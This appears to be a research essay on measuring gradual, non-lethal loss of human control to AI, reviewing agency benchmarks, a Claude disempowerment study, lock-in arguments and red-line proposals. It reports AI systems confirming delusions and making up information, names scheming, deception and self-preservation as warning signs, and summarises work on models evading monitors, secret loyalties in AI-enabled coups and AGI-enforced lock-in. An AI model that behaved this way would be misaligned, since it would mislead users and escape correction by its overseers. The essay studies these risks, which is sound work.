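Most of these calculations need a complete model of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a figure that analysts could calculate from records of what people tried to do and what happened. They have the users of an AI system in mind, but the arithmetic also fits an electorate. Let p be the share of cases in which people got what they were pursuing, and q the share in which they would have got it by chance. The score is

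d = p × log2(p/q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose four parties win equally often and each has its own budget, so q is 25 percent. If the winner's budget passes 70 percent of the time, the score is about 0.64 bits. If the same budget passes whoever wins, as in the hypothetical country, the winner's budget passes only 25 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so the score is 0. The formula therefore detects the country's loss of control, which the casualty counts and dollar figures miss.

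The score would still be about 0.42 bits if the winner's budget never passed, because outcomes that reliably go against voters' wishes still give information about those wishes. Analysts therefore have to check that the winner's budget passes more often than it would by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the estimate is only as good as the labels that record what people were trying to achieve, and that developers shouldn't use it to train a system. The labels are a big problem for an electorate, since people vote for the same party for different reasons.

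Scoring voters one at a time wouldn't show whether the electorate had lost control. In a country with ten million voters, a single vote almost never changes who governs, so each voter's influence over the budget is close to 0 bits with or without AI, and the average could hardly fall. The electorate as a whole can lose up to 2 bits per election in the example. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote to their 2026 paper that one could define a group's power by the goals its members could reach together, but their own formulas combine individual scores. Measuring societal loss of control requires the group version. Someone would have to decide which groups to include, and a country has far more possible groups than citizens.

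Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, don't produce a number. They list four things that a person, a group or humanity needs to be in control:

- It can set goals and later change them.
- It has a working control loop, so it can observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
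- The parts of the system it relies on pursue goals that fit together.

Voters in the hypothetical country can observe and decide, but they can't intervene, and the finance ministry no longer has staff who could draw up a budget by hand. The country therefore fails on the control loop and on capacity, and it can no longer change its goals. Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in degrees and depends on who is exercising it and at what level. For example, a family may have full control of its household while the electorate has none over taxes. A list like this is more informative than a total in bits, but two analysts could disagree about every item on it.

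### How models treat the people who use them

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test whether AI assistants support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting. They chose six behaviours and used one AI model to write thousands of user requests and select 500 for each behaviour. Another model graded the answers by subtracting points for specific faults. In one test, a student wants help working out why a statistic keeps falling, but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment got 10 out of 10, while one that explained the answer got 0.

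| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average over 25 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% | Twelve older models under 10%, four of the newest 62% to 81% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd preference, such as one for palindromes, ahead of money | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 40% | xAI highest at 51% |
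| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 62% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 94%, Claude 4 Sonnet 13% |

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. The changes between generations are more useful. Newer models asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's went from nearly always refusing close relationships to mostly accepting them, so better models evidently don't support agency automatically.

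The six scores also conflict. A model that does whatever the user wants respects odd preferences but also makes the user's life decisions on request. xAI's models did well on the behaviours that mostly involve following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushing back against the user. Someone who thinks adults may choose an AI companion would reverse the scoring in the last row. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what agency means and discourage using the results as a leaderboard.

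They also checked the AI grader against 468 human raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. A single human's agreement with the average of the other humans was 0.32. So the grader is fairly consistent with the typical human view, but people's views differ a lot.

The benchmark uses single requests in English, so it can't detect dependence that builds up over months. It also measures what the model does, but a person's control depends on how they respond, since they can ignore a pushy model or become dependent on a careful one.

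### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a situation as disempowering to the extent that people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. A chat transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

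One Claude model first filtered out conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of distortion. The Decoder gives the rates for the severe level:

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
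| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms appeared in roughly 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations. The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

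They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may not come back to tell Claude, and most users with false beliefs still held them.

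The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around June, but the increase took months, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

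Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have, both as individuals and as societies.

The classifier has weaknesses too. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The study covers only Claude, and it examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

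The study's definition of disempowerment is the main obstacle to measuring it in the hypothetical country. Sharma and colleagues explicitly exclude people who see the world accurately and act on their own values, but whose actions have no effect. The country's voters fit that description exactly, so applying the study's method would show no disempowerment among them.

Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The new study suggests how the individual problem might contribute to the social one. Before AI replaces workers entirely, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the people who work with AI let it make their value judgements, more and more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody chose.

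### Why states and firms might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people. They think elections and consumer choice are part of the reason, but put more weight on institutions needing people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because these people can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, even a selfish government has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

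AI could remove those reasons step by step. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so competition pushes other firms to do the same. As income moves from wages to the owners of AI, the state collects more of its taxes from them and has less to lose by neglecting everyone else. If AI also does the work of officials and police, the state no longer depends on people who might refuse an order. These changes reinforce one another because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and culture in ways that favour further automation.

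Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which often tax their citizens lightly and rarely listen to them. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has large oil revenue and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Being needed also doesn't guarantee people power, since slave economies depended on the labour of people who had no say in how they were governed. The need for people's labour therefore seems to be one of several sources of their influence, and how much influence they would lose without it depends on how well laws and elections protect that influence on their own.

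Critics also argue that people don't need bargaining power if the AI systems work for them. Citizens could own shares in the firms that use AI, tax the rest and have AI advisers defend their interests. The reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and would welcome a handover to aligned AI. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that such answers move the problem from one institution to another. When asked who will protect people from the economy, critics point to the state, and when asked who will keep the state on people's side, they point to something else. That is a fair objection to anyone who considers one institution at a time, but it doesn't show that all the institutions will fail together, which someone would have to check with data.

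### Indicators for a whole society

Much of the work on indicators is about the AI models themselves. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, learning the wrong goal, and drift in a model's behaviour. None of these would appear in a country whose AI systems all worked as intended.

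Kulveit and colleagues propose different indicators. For the economy, they suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, as well as labour's share of income. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI produces and how many people form relationships with it. For the state, they would track the complexity of legislation, AI's role in making and enforcing law, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

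Labour's share of income is the easiest to find. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It is what one would expect to see if AI were making workers less necessary, but there are other explanations:

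- The share had been falling, with interruptions, for about half a century, so most of the decline came before AI could replace many workers.
- A boom in profits can lower the share even if AI replaces nobody. If total income grows from 100 to 110 and pay from 52 to 54.6, workers earn 5 percent more and their share still drops to 49.6 percent.
- The figure leaves out what people earn from their own businesses and shares, which may also give them influence.

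Tax revenue is a more direct measure, because Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that no longer needs its citizens' money. In 2024, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, according to the Congressional Budget Office. By that measure, the government still depends heavily on its people. But income tax also covers investment gains, so an AI stock market boom could keep revenue up even as the government relied less and less on ordinary wages.

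The share of decisions that AI makes without human review seems a more direct measure of control, but no country collects this figure. The EU has partial data, because large online platforms must record their decisions to remove or restrict content in a public database and state whether each decision was automated. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, in which Claude does a task with little human involvement. But somebody may still have checked the results, and not every task is a decision. Any such percentage also depends on how decisions are counted, because counting them equally would give a million deleted spam messages more weight than one automated national budget.

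Human review doesn't guarantee control either. From 2016, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients under its Robodebt scheme, mostly without an official checking the sums. After legal challenges, it abandoned the scheme and refunded the money, so the public could still reverse decisions that no human had reviewed. In the Netherlands, officials did review the childcare benefit applications that an algorithm had flagged, and the tax authority still wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Control in both countries depended on whether people could get the decisions overturned, which a count of reviewed cases doesn't measure.

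The last indicator on the list, whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes, fits the hypothetical country best. Political scientists studied it long before current AI systems existed. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of the wealthy and of interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect.

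If that is right, AI can hardly lower the score in the United States, because it was already near zero. Other researchers have objected that middle-income and rich Americans agree on about nine proposals in ten, so average citizens often get what they want even if they aren't the cause. As with the punctual trains, a government can satisfy people without being under their control. To tell satisfaction from control, researchers have to check whether policy follows when the public changes its mind or its government. The hypothetical country loses control over fifteen years, so with an election every four years, they would have three or four elections to study.

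## Can permanence be given a threshold?

After three or four elections, observers could tell that voters in the hypothetical country have lost control of the budget, but not whether they will ever get it back. How long the loss lasts matters more than how bad it is in any one year. Suppose a war makes life half as good for five years, which is equivalent to losing two and a half good years. A loss of control that makes life only a tenth worse does the same harm in 25 years, and forty times as much in a thousand.

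A lasting loss of control also takes away people's protection against later mistakes. Bostrom and Ord both include permanence in their definitions of existential catastrophe.

### How long people would have to wait

Let h be the chance that people reverse a loss of control in any given year. If h never changes, the loss lasts at least t years with probability (1 − h)^t. If h is 1 percent, the loss has an even chance of lasting at least 69 years or so, and if h is 0.1 percent, about 690 years.

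Showing with 95 percent confidence that h is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a reversal, because if h were exactly 0.1 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. This is an example of the rule of three, a statistical shortcut which says that if an event hasn't happened in many years (n), its yearly chance is probably below 3/n.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Years without a reversal needed to show that the chance is lower |
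|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 0.003% | 28 |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.0135% | About 5,100 years | 99% | About 22,000 |

If voters in the hypothetical country failed to regain control for another fifteen years, an analyst could conclude only that h was probably below 18 percent. At 18 percent, the half-life would be three and a half years.

Observing a hundred countries for thirty years would also provide 3,000 years of data. But the countries would have to be alike and independent, and countries that bought their AI systems from the same few companies wouldn't be independent. In reality h also changes over time. It might rise as people become dissatisfied, or fall as the last officials who can draw up a budget by hand retire. And a long period without a reversal is weak evidence of permanence if nobody attempted one, since people who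 are content might keep an arrangement for a century even if they could change it in a week.

The last row of the table comes from *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023), a philosophy paper that compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing an existential catastrophe. Prevention has its full value only if its effects last, so Tarsney includes a constant yearly chance that later events undo them. In a version of the model where civilisation spreads through space, prevention has the higher expected value if that chance is below about 0.0135 percent. Tarsney thinks the model could also apply to lasting improvements in political institutions. This is one of the few numbers for persistence derived from a decision that depends on it, but it applies to a single choice between two ways of spending money and assumes that people will settle other star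 systems.

### Seven days in power

Political scientists who study coups use a much shorter period. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, and count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They set no minimum number of deaths, and most coups are bloodless, so the seven-day rule is a working threshold for one kind of non-lethal loss of control.

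Powell and Thyne admit that their one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". It excludes the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. But anyone can check whether seven days have passed. A rival definition depends on whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, and researchers can rarely find out what plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders held elections and banned members of the military from running. When a coup attempt took place in Niger on August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne promised on their website to record the outcome within a week.

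Researchers had trouble agreeing even on events as clear as coups. Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier datasets and rejected about 810 of the 1,259 alleged coups, mostly because they couldn't verify the event, it was only a plot or rumour, or rebels outside the state had carried it out.

The seven-day threshold also doesn't measure permanence. By the arithmetic above, holding power for seven days shows only that the daily chance of losing it is probably below 35 percent. Researchers can study separately how long the new rulers last, counting from the date of the coup.

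The hypothetical country has no such date, and its parliament approved every step. Powell and Thyne exclude lawful changes and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. An AI-enabled coup by generals would count if they acted openly.

### What could make a loss of control last

Nobody can wait 3,000 years, so a threshold for permanence has to rest on conditions that people can check in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what those conditions might be. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's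 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
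4. It regularly reloads the original copy to check that later systems haven't drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. He also lists other developments that would remove the usual causes of political change:

- Rulers might stop dying, or run on computers as copies of themselves.
- They might choose the values of the next generation, which would make surveillance unnecessary because nobody would want to rebel.
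- People might modify their own minds so that they could never give up a belief.
- Inventors might eventually run out of major technologies to discover, so that new ones no longer upset the existing order.
- One group might dominate the world and have no rivals left.
- Defending territory might become so much easier than conquering it that the first division of space lasts indefinitely.

None of this has to be in place at the start. Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 percent in the first period and halves each time the period doubles, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 percent per period, they are certain to lose power eventually,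 but they still have a 35 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

MacAskill expects the range of possible values of the future to narrow considerably this century, with the variance falling by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. But his account doesn't provide a threshold. He adopts the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, under which a feature of the world is locked in once notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen significantly, and he concedes that no sharp line separates "notable" or "significant" from anything less. One of the competing definitions collected in *What is lock-in* also lacks a threshold, because it requires a property to be "very probable" for "a very large amount of time". Someone could put numbers on these terms, but nobody alive could check the estimates.

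MacAskill also points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave would miss rulers who could change course but never will. This complicates finding conditions to check, since it is easier to inspect what a government can do than to predict what it will want in a century.

### Objections to lock-in

No political order has lasted forever, and many people expect the effects of present choices to fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. This analogy shows that constant change can end, but not that it will, so the argument depends on whether the mechanisms for making a political order permanent would work.

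The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a ruler's values would stay locked in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post reviewing MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them and still change their values. He adds that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. A ruler would also have to take over the world first. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book might allow this, in which a single AI suddenly outgrows everyone else, and he considers it unlikely.

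Reloading an original copy partly addresses Hanson's argument, since firms and cities have no such safeguard against drift. But an unchanged AGI would still have to apply old rules to situations its makers never imagined, and software often stops working because the world around it has changed. The first step in MacAskill's plan also requires developers to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which they can't yet do reliably.

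Hanson also objects that a central power strong enough to stop one set of values from taking over could itself freeze the values it prefers. Anyone who wants to enforce a threshold for lock-in faces this problem, because the enforcer would need powers that people could later take back.

Karnofsky, whose tripwires rely on dollar figures, had made a similar case for lock-in before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he conceded that his discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. The later paper provides much of the missing detail, but it addresses whether lock-in would be technically feasible, not how likely it is.

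The hypothetical country doesn't fit these scenarios well, because nobody there is trying to hold on to power. Its arrangements last for more ordinary reasons. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, describes how sunk costs, routines, and the need for many people to change at once make technologies hard to reverse. A financial crisis, a rival country or a better technology could still bring about a reversal. The hypothetical country is locked in only in the weaker sense that reversal is difficult, and its description doesn't establish that the loss of control is permanent.

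### Feedback between people and models

People might also stop reversing decisions because they no longer think of alternatives. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether conversations with AI could have this effect. A model learns from what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from the beliefs it has reinforced.

They first describe the loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI are trying to estimate the same unknown number. People take noisy measurements of their own and share their beliefs with the AI, which combines them and reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it on. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

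(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ1 is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ2 is how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The product (N − 1)λ1λ2 works like the reproduction number of a disease. Below 1, each round of copying adds less confidence than the last, and the group finds the truth. Above 1, the copied confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the evidence never outweighs it. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both levels of trust are above 0.1.

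This is close to what a threshold for permanence should look like, because it uses present conditions to predict an irreversible outcome. But the result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. With a billion users, almost any trust would exceed the threshold. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of a single source, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to exceed it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI doesn't learn from people would work against lock-in.

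The researchers next ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarised everyone's opinions in the role of an expert, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics, they converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts.

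Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

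Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downward in all three cases the researchers could study. Among the most active 1 percent of users, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main measure's result fell just short of significance.

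Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Topics can also narrow without opinions narrowing, and a drop within one year isn't lock-in. To test for permanence, researchers would have to withdraw or change the model and see whether diversity recovered.

Later work supports parts of the hypothesis:

- *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users of WildChat and of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot users narrowed the range of things they used AI for. On WildChat, less active users widened it, and the most active showed no significant change. The study counted tasks and subjects, not opinions.
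- *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs involving delusional beliefs. A statistical model in which people and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only people influenced chatbots. This is good evidence of a feedback loop within conversations, but in an unusual group of users, and it doesn't show that the loop continues through the training of new models.
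- *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) re-examined a claim that different companies' models give very similar answers. The original study had asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found two main clusters. The new one tests eleven more topics and points out that there is no matched human baseline, without which nobody can say how much more varied people's answers would be.

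Two mathematical models from July 2026 suggest what might make the narrowing better or worse. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds that a shared AI can make everyone's writing much more alike, but personalised models can preserve differences. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation, which they think replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, because people can remain different from each other while each stops changing their mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that AI anchored to existing norms slows changes in those norms, especially when it influences well-connected people. In the arithmetic above, that lowers h, but not to zero.

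### Measuring how hard a reversal would be

Governments could measure how hard a reversal would be today instead of predicting whether one will ever happen. The most practical measure is the time and cost of restoring human operation, which the persistence axis in *The Loss of Control Playbook* doesn't capture. A finance ministry could test this by switching off its AI systems for a week and asking its staff to draft part of the budget. If they couldn't, the ministry could estimate how long it would take to hire and train people who could.

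*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills as they delegate work to AI. In the model, human capability drops abruptly beyond a critical level of AI ability, and removing the AI doesn't simply restore it. The paper recommends regular "fire drills" in which people work without AI. In one scenario with very capable AI, doing 20 percent of tasks this way preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline. These figures come from the model, and researchers still have to test its predictions of an abrupt drop and uneven recovery.

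Even a ministry that could resume the work tomorrow might never have a reason to, so it also matters who can order a reversal. Suppose a parliament, a constitutional court and three other bodies can each end the arrangement alone, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 percent a year, which cuts the arrangement's half-life from 34 years to about 7. This calculation assumes the bodies act independently. If all five take advice from the same AI system, they may provide little more protection than one. If all five have to agree, adding another body makes a reversal less likely, so counting institutions could be badly misleading.

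Economists have a way to put a value on the ability to change course. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. People can't undo the development if they later learn that the land was worth more intact. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" in such decisions as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain and people can expect to learn more.

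Suppose an irreversible handover to AI has a value of 100 if it goes well and −300 if it goes badly, with a 20 percent chance of going badly. Handing over now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. If the government could learn during a year's delay which outcome to expect, it would hand over only in the good case, for an expected value of 80. The information is therefore worth 60. If the delay reduces expected value by 10, the government should wait.

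With these figures, waiting is better whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above about 3 percent. That is a usable threshold for an irreversible commitment, and it doesn't require anyone to observe permanence. But someone has to decide how bad a failed handover would be, and a government that counted only deaths and dollars might count that harm as zero. The calculation also assumes that a year's delay would show whether the handover would go badly. People may have to use AI systems to learn how they govern, in which case a reversible handover would provide that information and some of the benefits.

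## What thresholds for non-lethal loss of control have been proposed, and do they work?

A government could apply a rule about irreversible commitments before it hands its decisions over to AI. Most of the thresholds that researchers and campaigners have proposed apply to AI models instead. Many of them don't depend on a death toll, but they prohibit things that the obedient systems in the hypothetical country never do. A few proposals come closer to covering the country's problem, and other thresholds could come closer still.

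### Red lines

A red line is a prohibition that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. The best-known ones for AI come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The first IDAIS statement, which CHAI, a Berkeley research centre, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended immediately terminating any system that crosses a red line, including all its copies, and asked governments to preserve their ability to do this.

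IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, proposes five lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
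- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, power and deception don't depend on casualties or money. The one on power comes closest to covering societal loss of control, but it is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what counts as "unduly". In the hypothetical country, the ministries gave AI systems enormous influence. The systems did nothing to get it, so they probably haven't crossed the line.

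Later meetings focused more on enforcing the red lines than on defining them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines. The 2025 Shanghai meeting called for red lines again, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. By 2026 the scientists considered other risks more urgent. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement about cyberattacks and biological misuse that mentions loss of control as one of the challenges ahead.

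China's leaders may have a broader idea of control than the scientists do. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* discusses an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that human control includes preserving people's judgement and power. This broader idea would be relevant to the hypothetical country, though a one-party state could also use it to protect its own power.

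More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025 and asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not announced an agreement. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. One example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing any system that people can't immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control over it. The hypothetical country would comply with this principle because every system there has a working off switch.

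The campaign's organisers came closer to addressing the country's problem in December 2025, when they brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists the lines that had notable support there, though not full consensus. Under one, AI could recommend actions in critical infrastructure and large-scale finance but not carry them out without a human's approval. The hypothetical country could comply by paying officials to approve every recommendation without reviewing it. Participants foresaw this problem in military systems, where it is hard to verify that a human overseer does more than rubber-stamp decisions.

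Another proposed threshold would require that people be able to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives. Someone could then appeal a refused loan, but not the practice of letting AI decide on loans.

### Thresholds based on tests of models

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025), written for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, defines intolerable risks broadly enough to include severe harm to human rights and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An earlier draft covered only capabilities that people could misuse. After two workshops, the researchers added slower risks because they expected the most insidious harm to come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical domains.

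Raman and colleagues' thresholds are much narrower than their definition. A model crosses the autonomy threshold if, for example, it can copy itself, and the deception threshold if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. It can cross either without harming anyone. Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold should come several levels before the real red line, to leave a margin of safety, but their table puts the autonomy threshold at self-replication itself.

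Raman and colleagues' threshold for socioeconomic disruption is a system that can displace so many jobs that, without remedies such as a basic income, large groups have no means to subsist. The hypothetical country is getting richer, so it never comes near this threshold. Raman and colleagues also mention enfeeblement, people becoming weaker through dependence on AI, as an effect that still needs a threshold. They state that they don't draw red lines for outcomes.

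Their approach to discrimination would be a better model for measuring lost control. It includes regular audits that compare outcomes across groups over time, and treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as typically showing little disparity. Auditors could similarly test the country as well as its AI models by checking every few years whether policy still changes after an election.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is meant to predict loss of control. It scores models on three factors: misaligned motives, such as seeking power; the capability to do harm; and the ability to evade monitoring. The three scores are multiplied, so a highly capable model with no misaligned motives gets a zero.

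The researchers scored 13 models on 29 tasks, then tested them in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. For individual models in individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score explains about a third of the variation.

With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. The simulated cases also combine the same motives, capabilities and kinds of evasion that the score measures, which makes a high correlation more likely. In one published example, the model had instructions to keep a secret copy of malicious code, so its failure may reflect obedience as much as a bad motive.

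The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues consider this too low to enable loss of control, but they don't say what score would be high enough. They do use a cut-off of 0.3 to choose which bad tendencies to train out of a model. The systems in the hypothetical country have no misaligned motives and don't evade anyone, so they would score zero however much people depended on them.

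### Rules against coups

Some proposals deal with power concentration. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a very small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could give their systems secret loyalties that tests don't reveal. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking.

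They recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against such uses, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best models with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. These safeguards are sensible, but they aren't thresholds, because they don't depend on how many soldiers AI has replaced or how exclusive the insiders' access has become.

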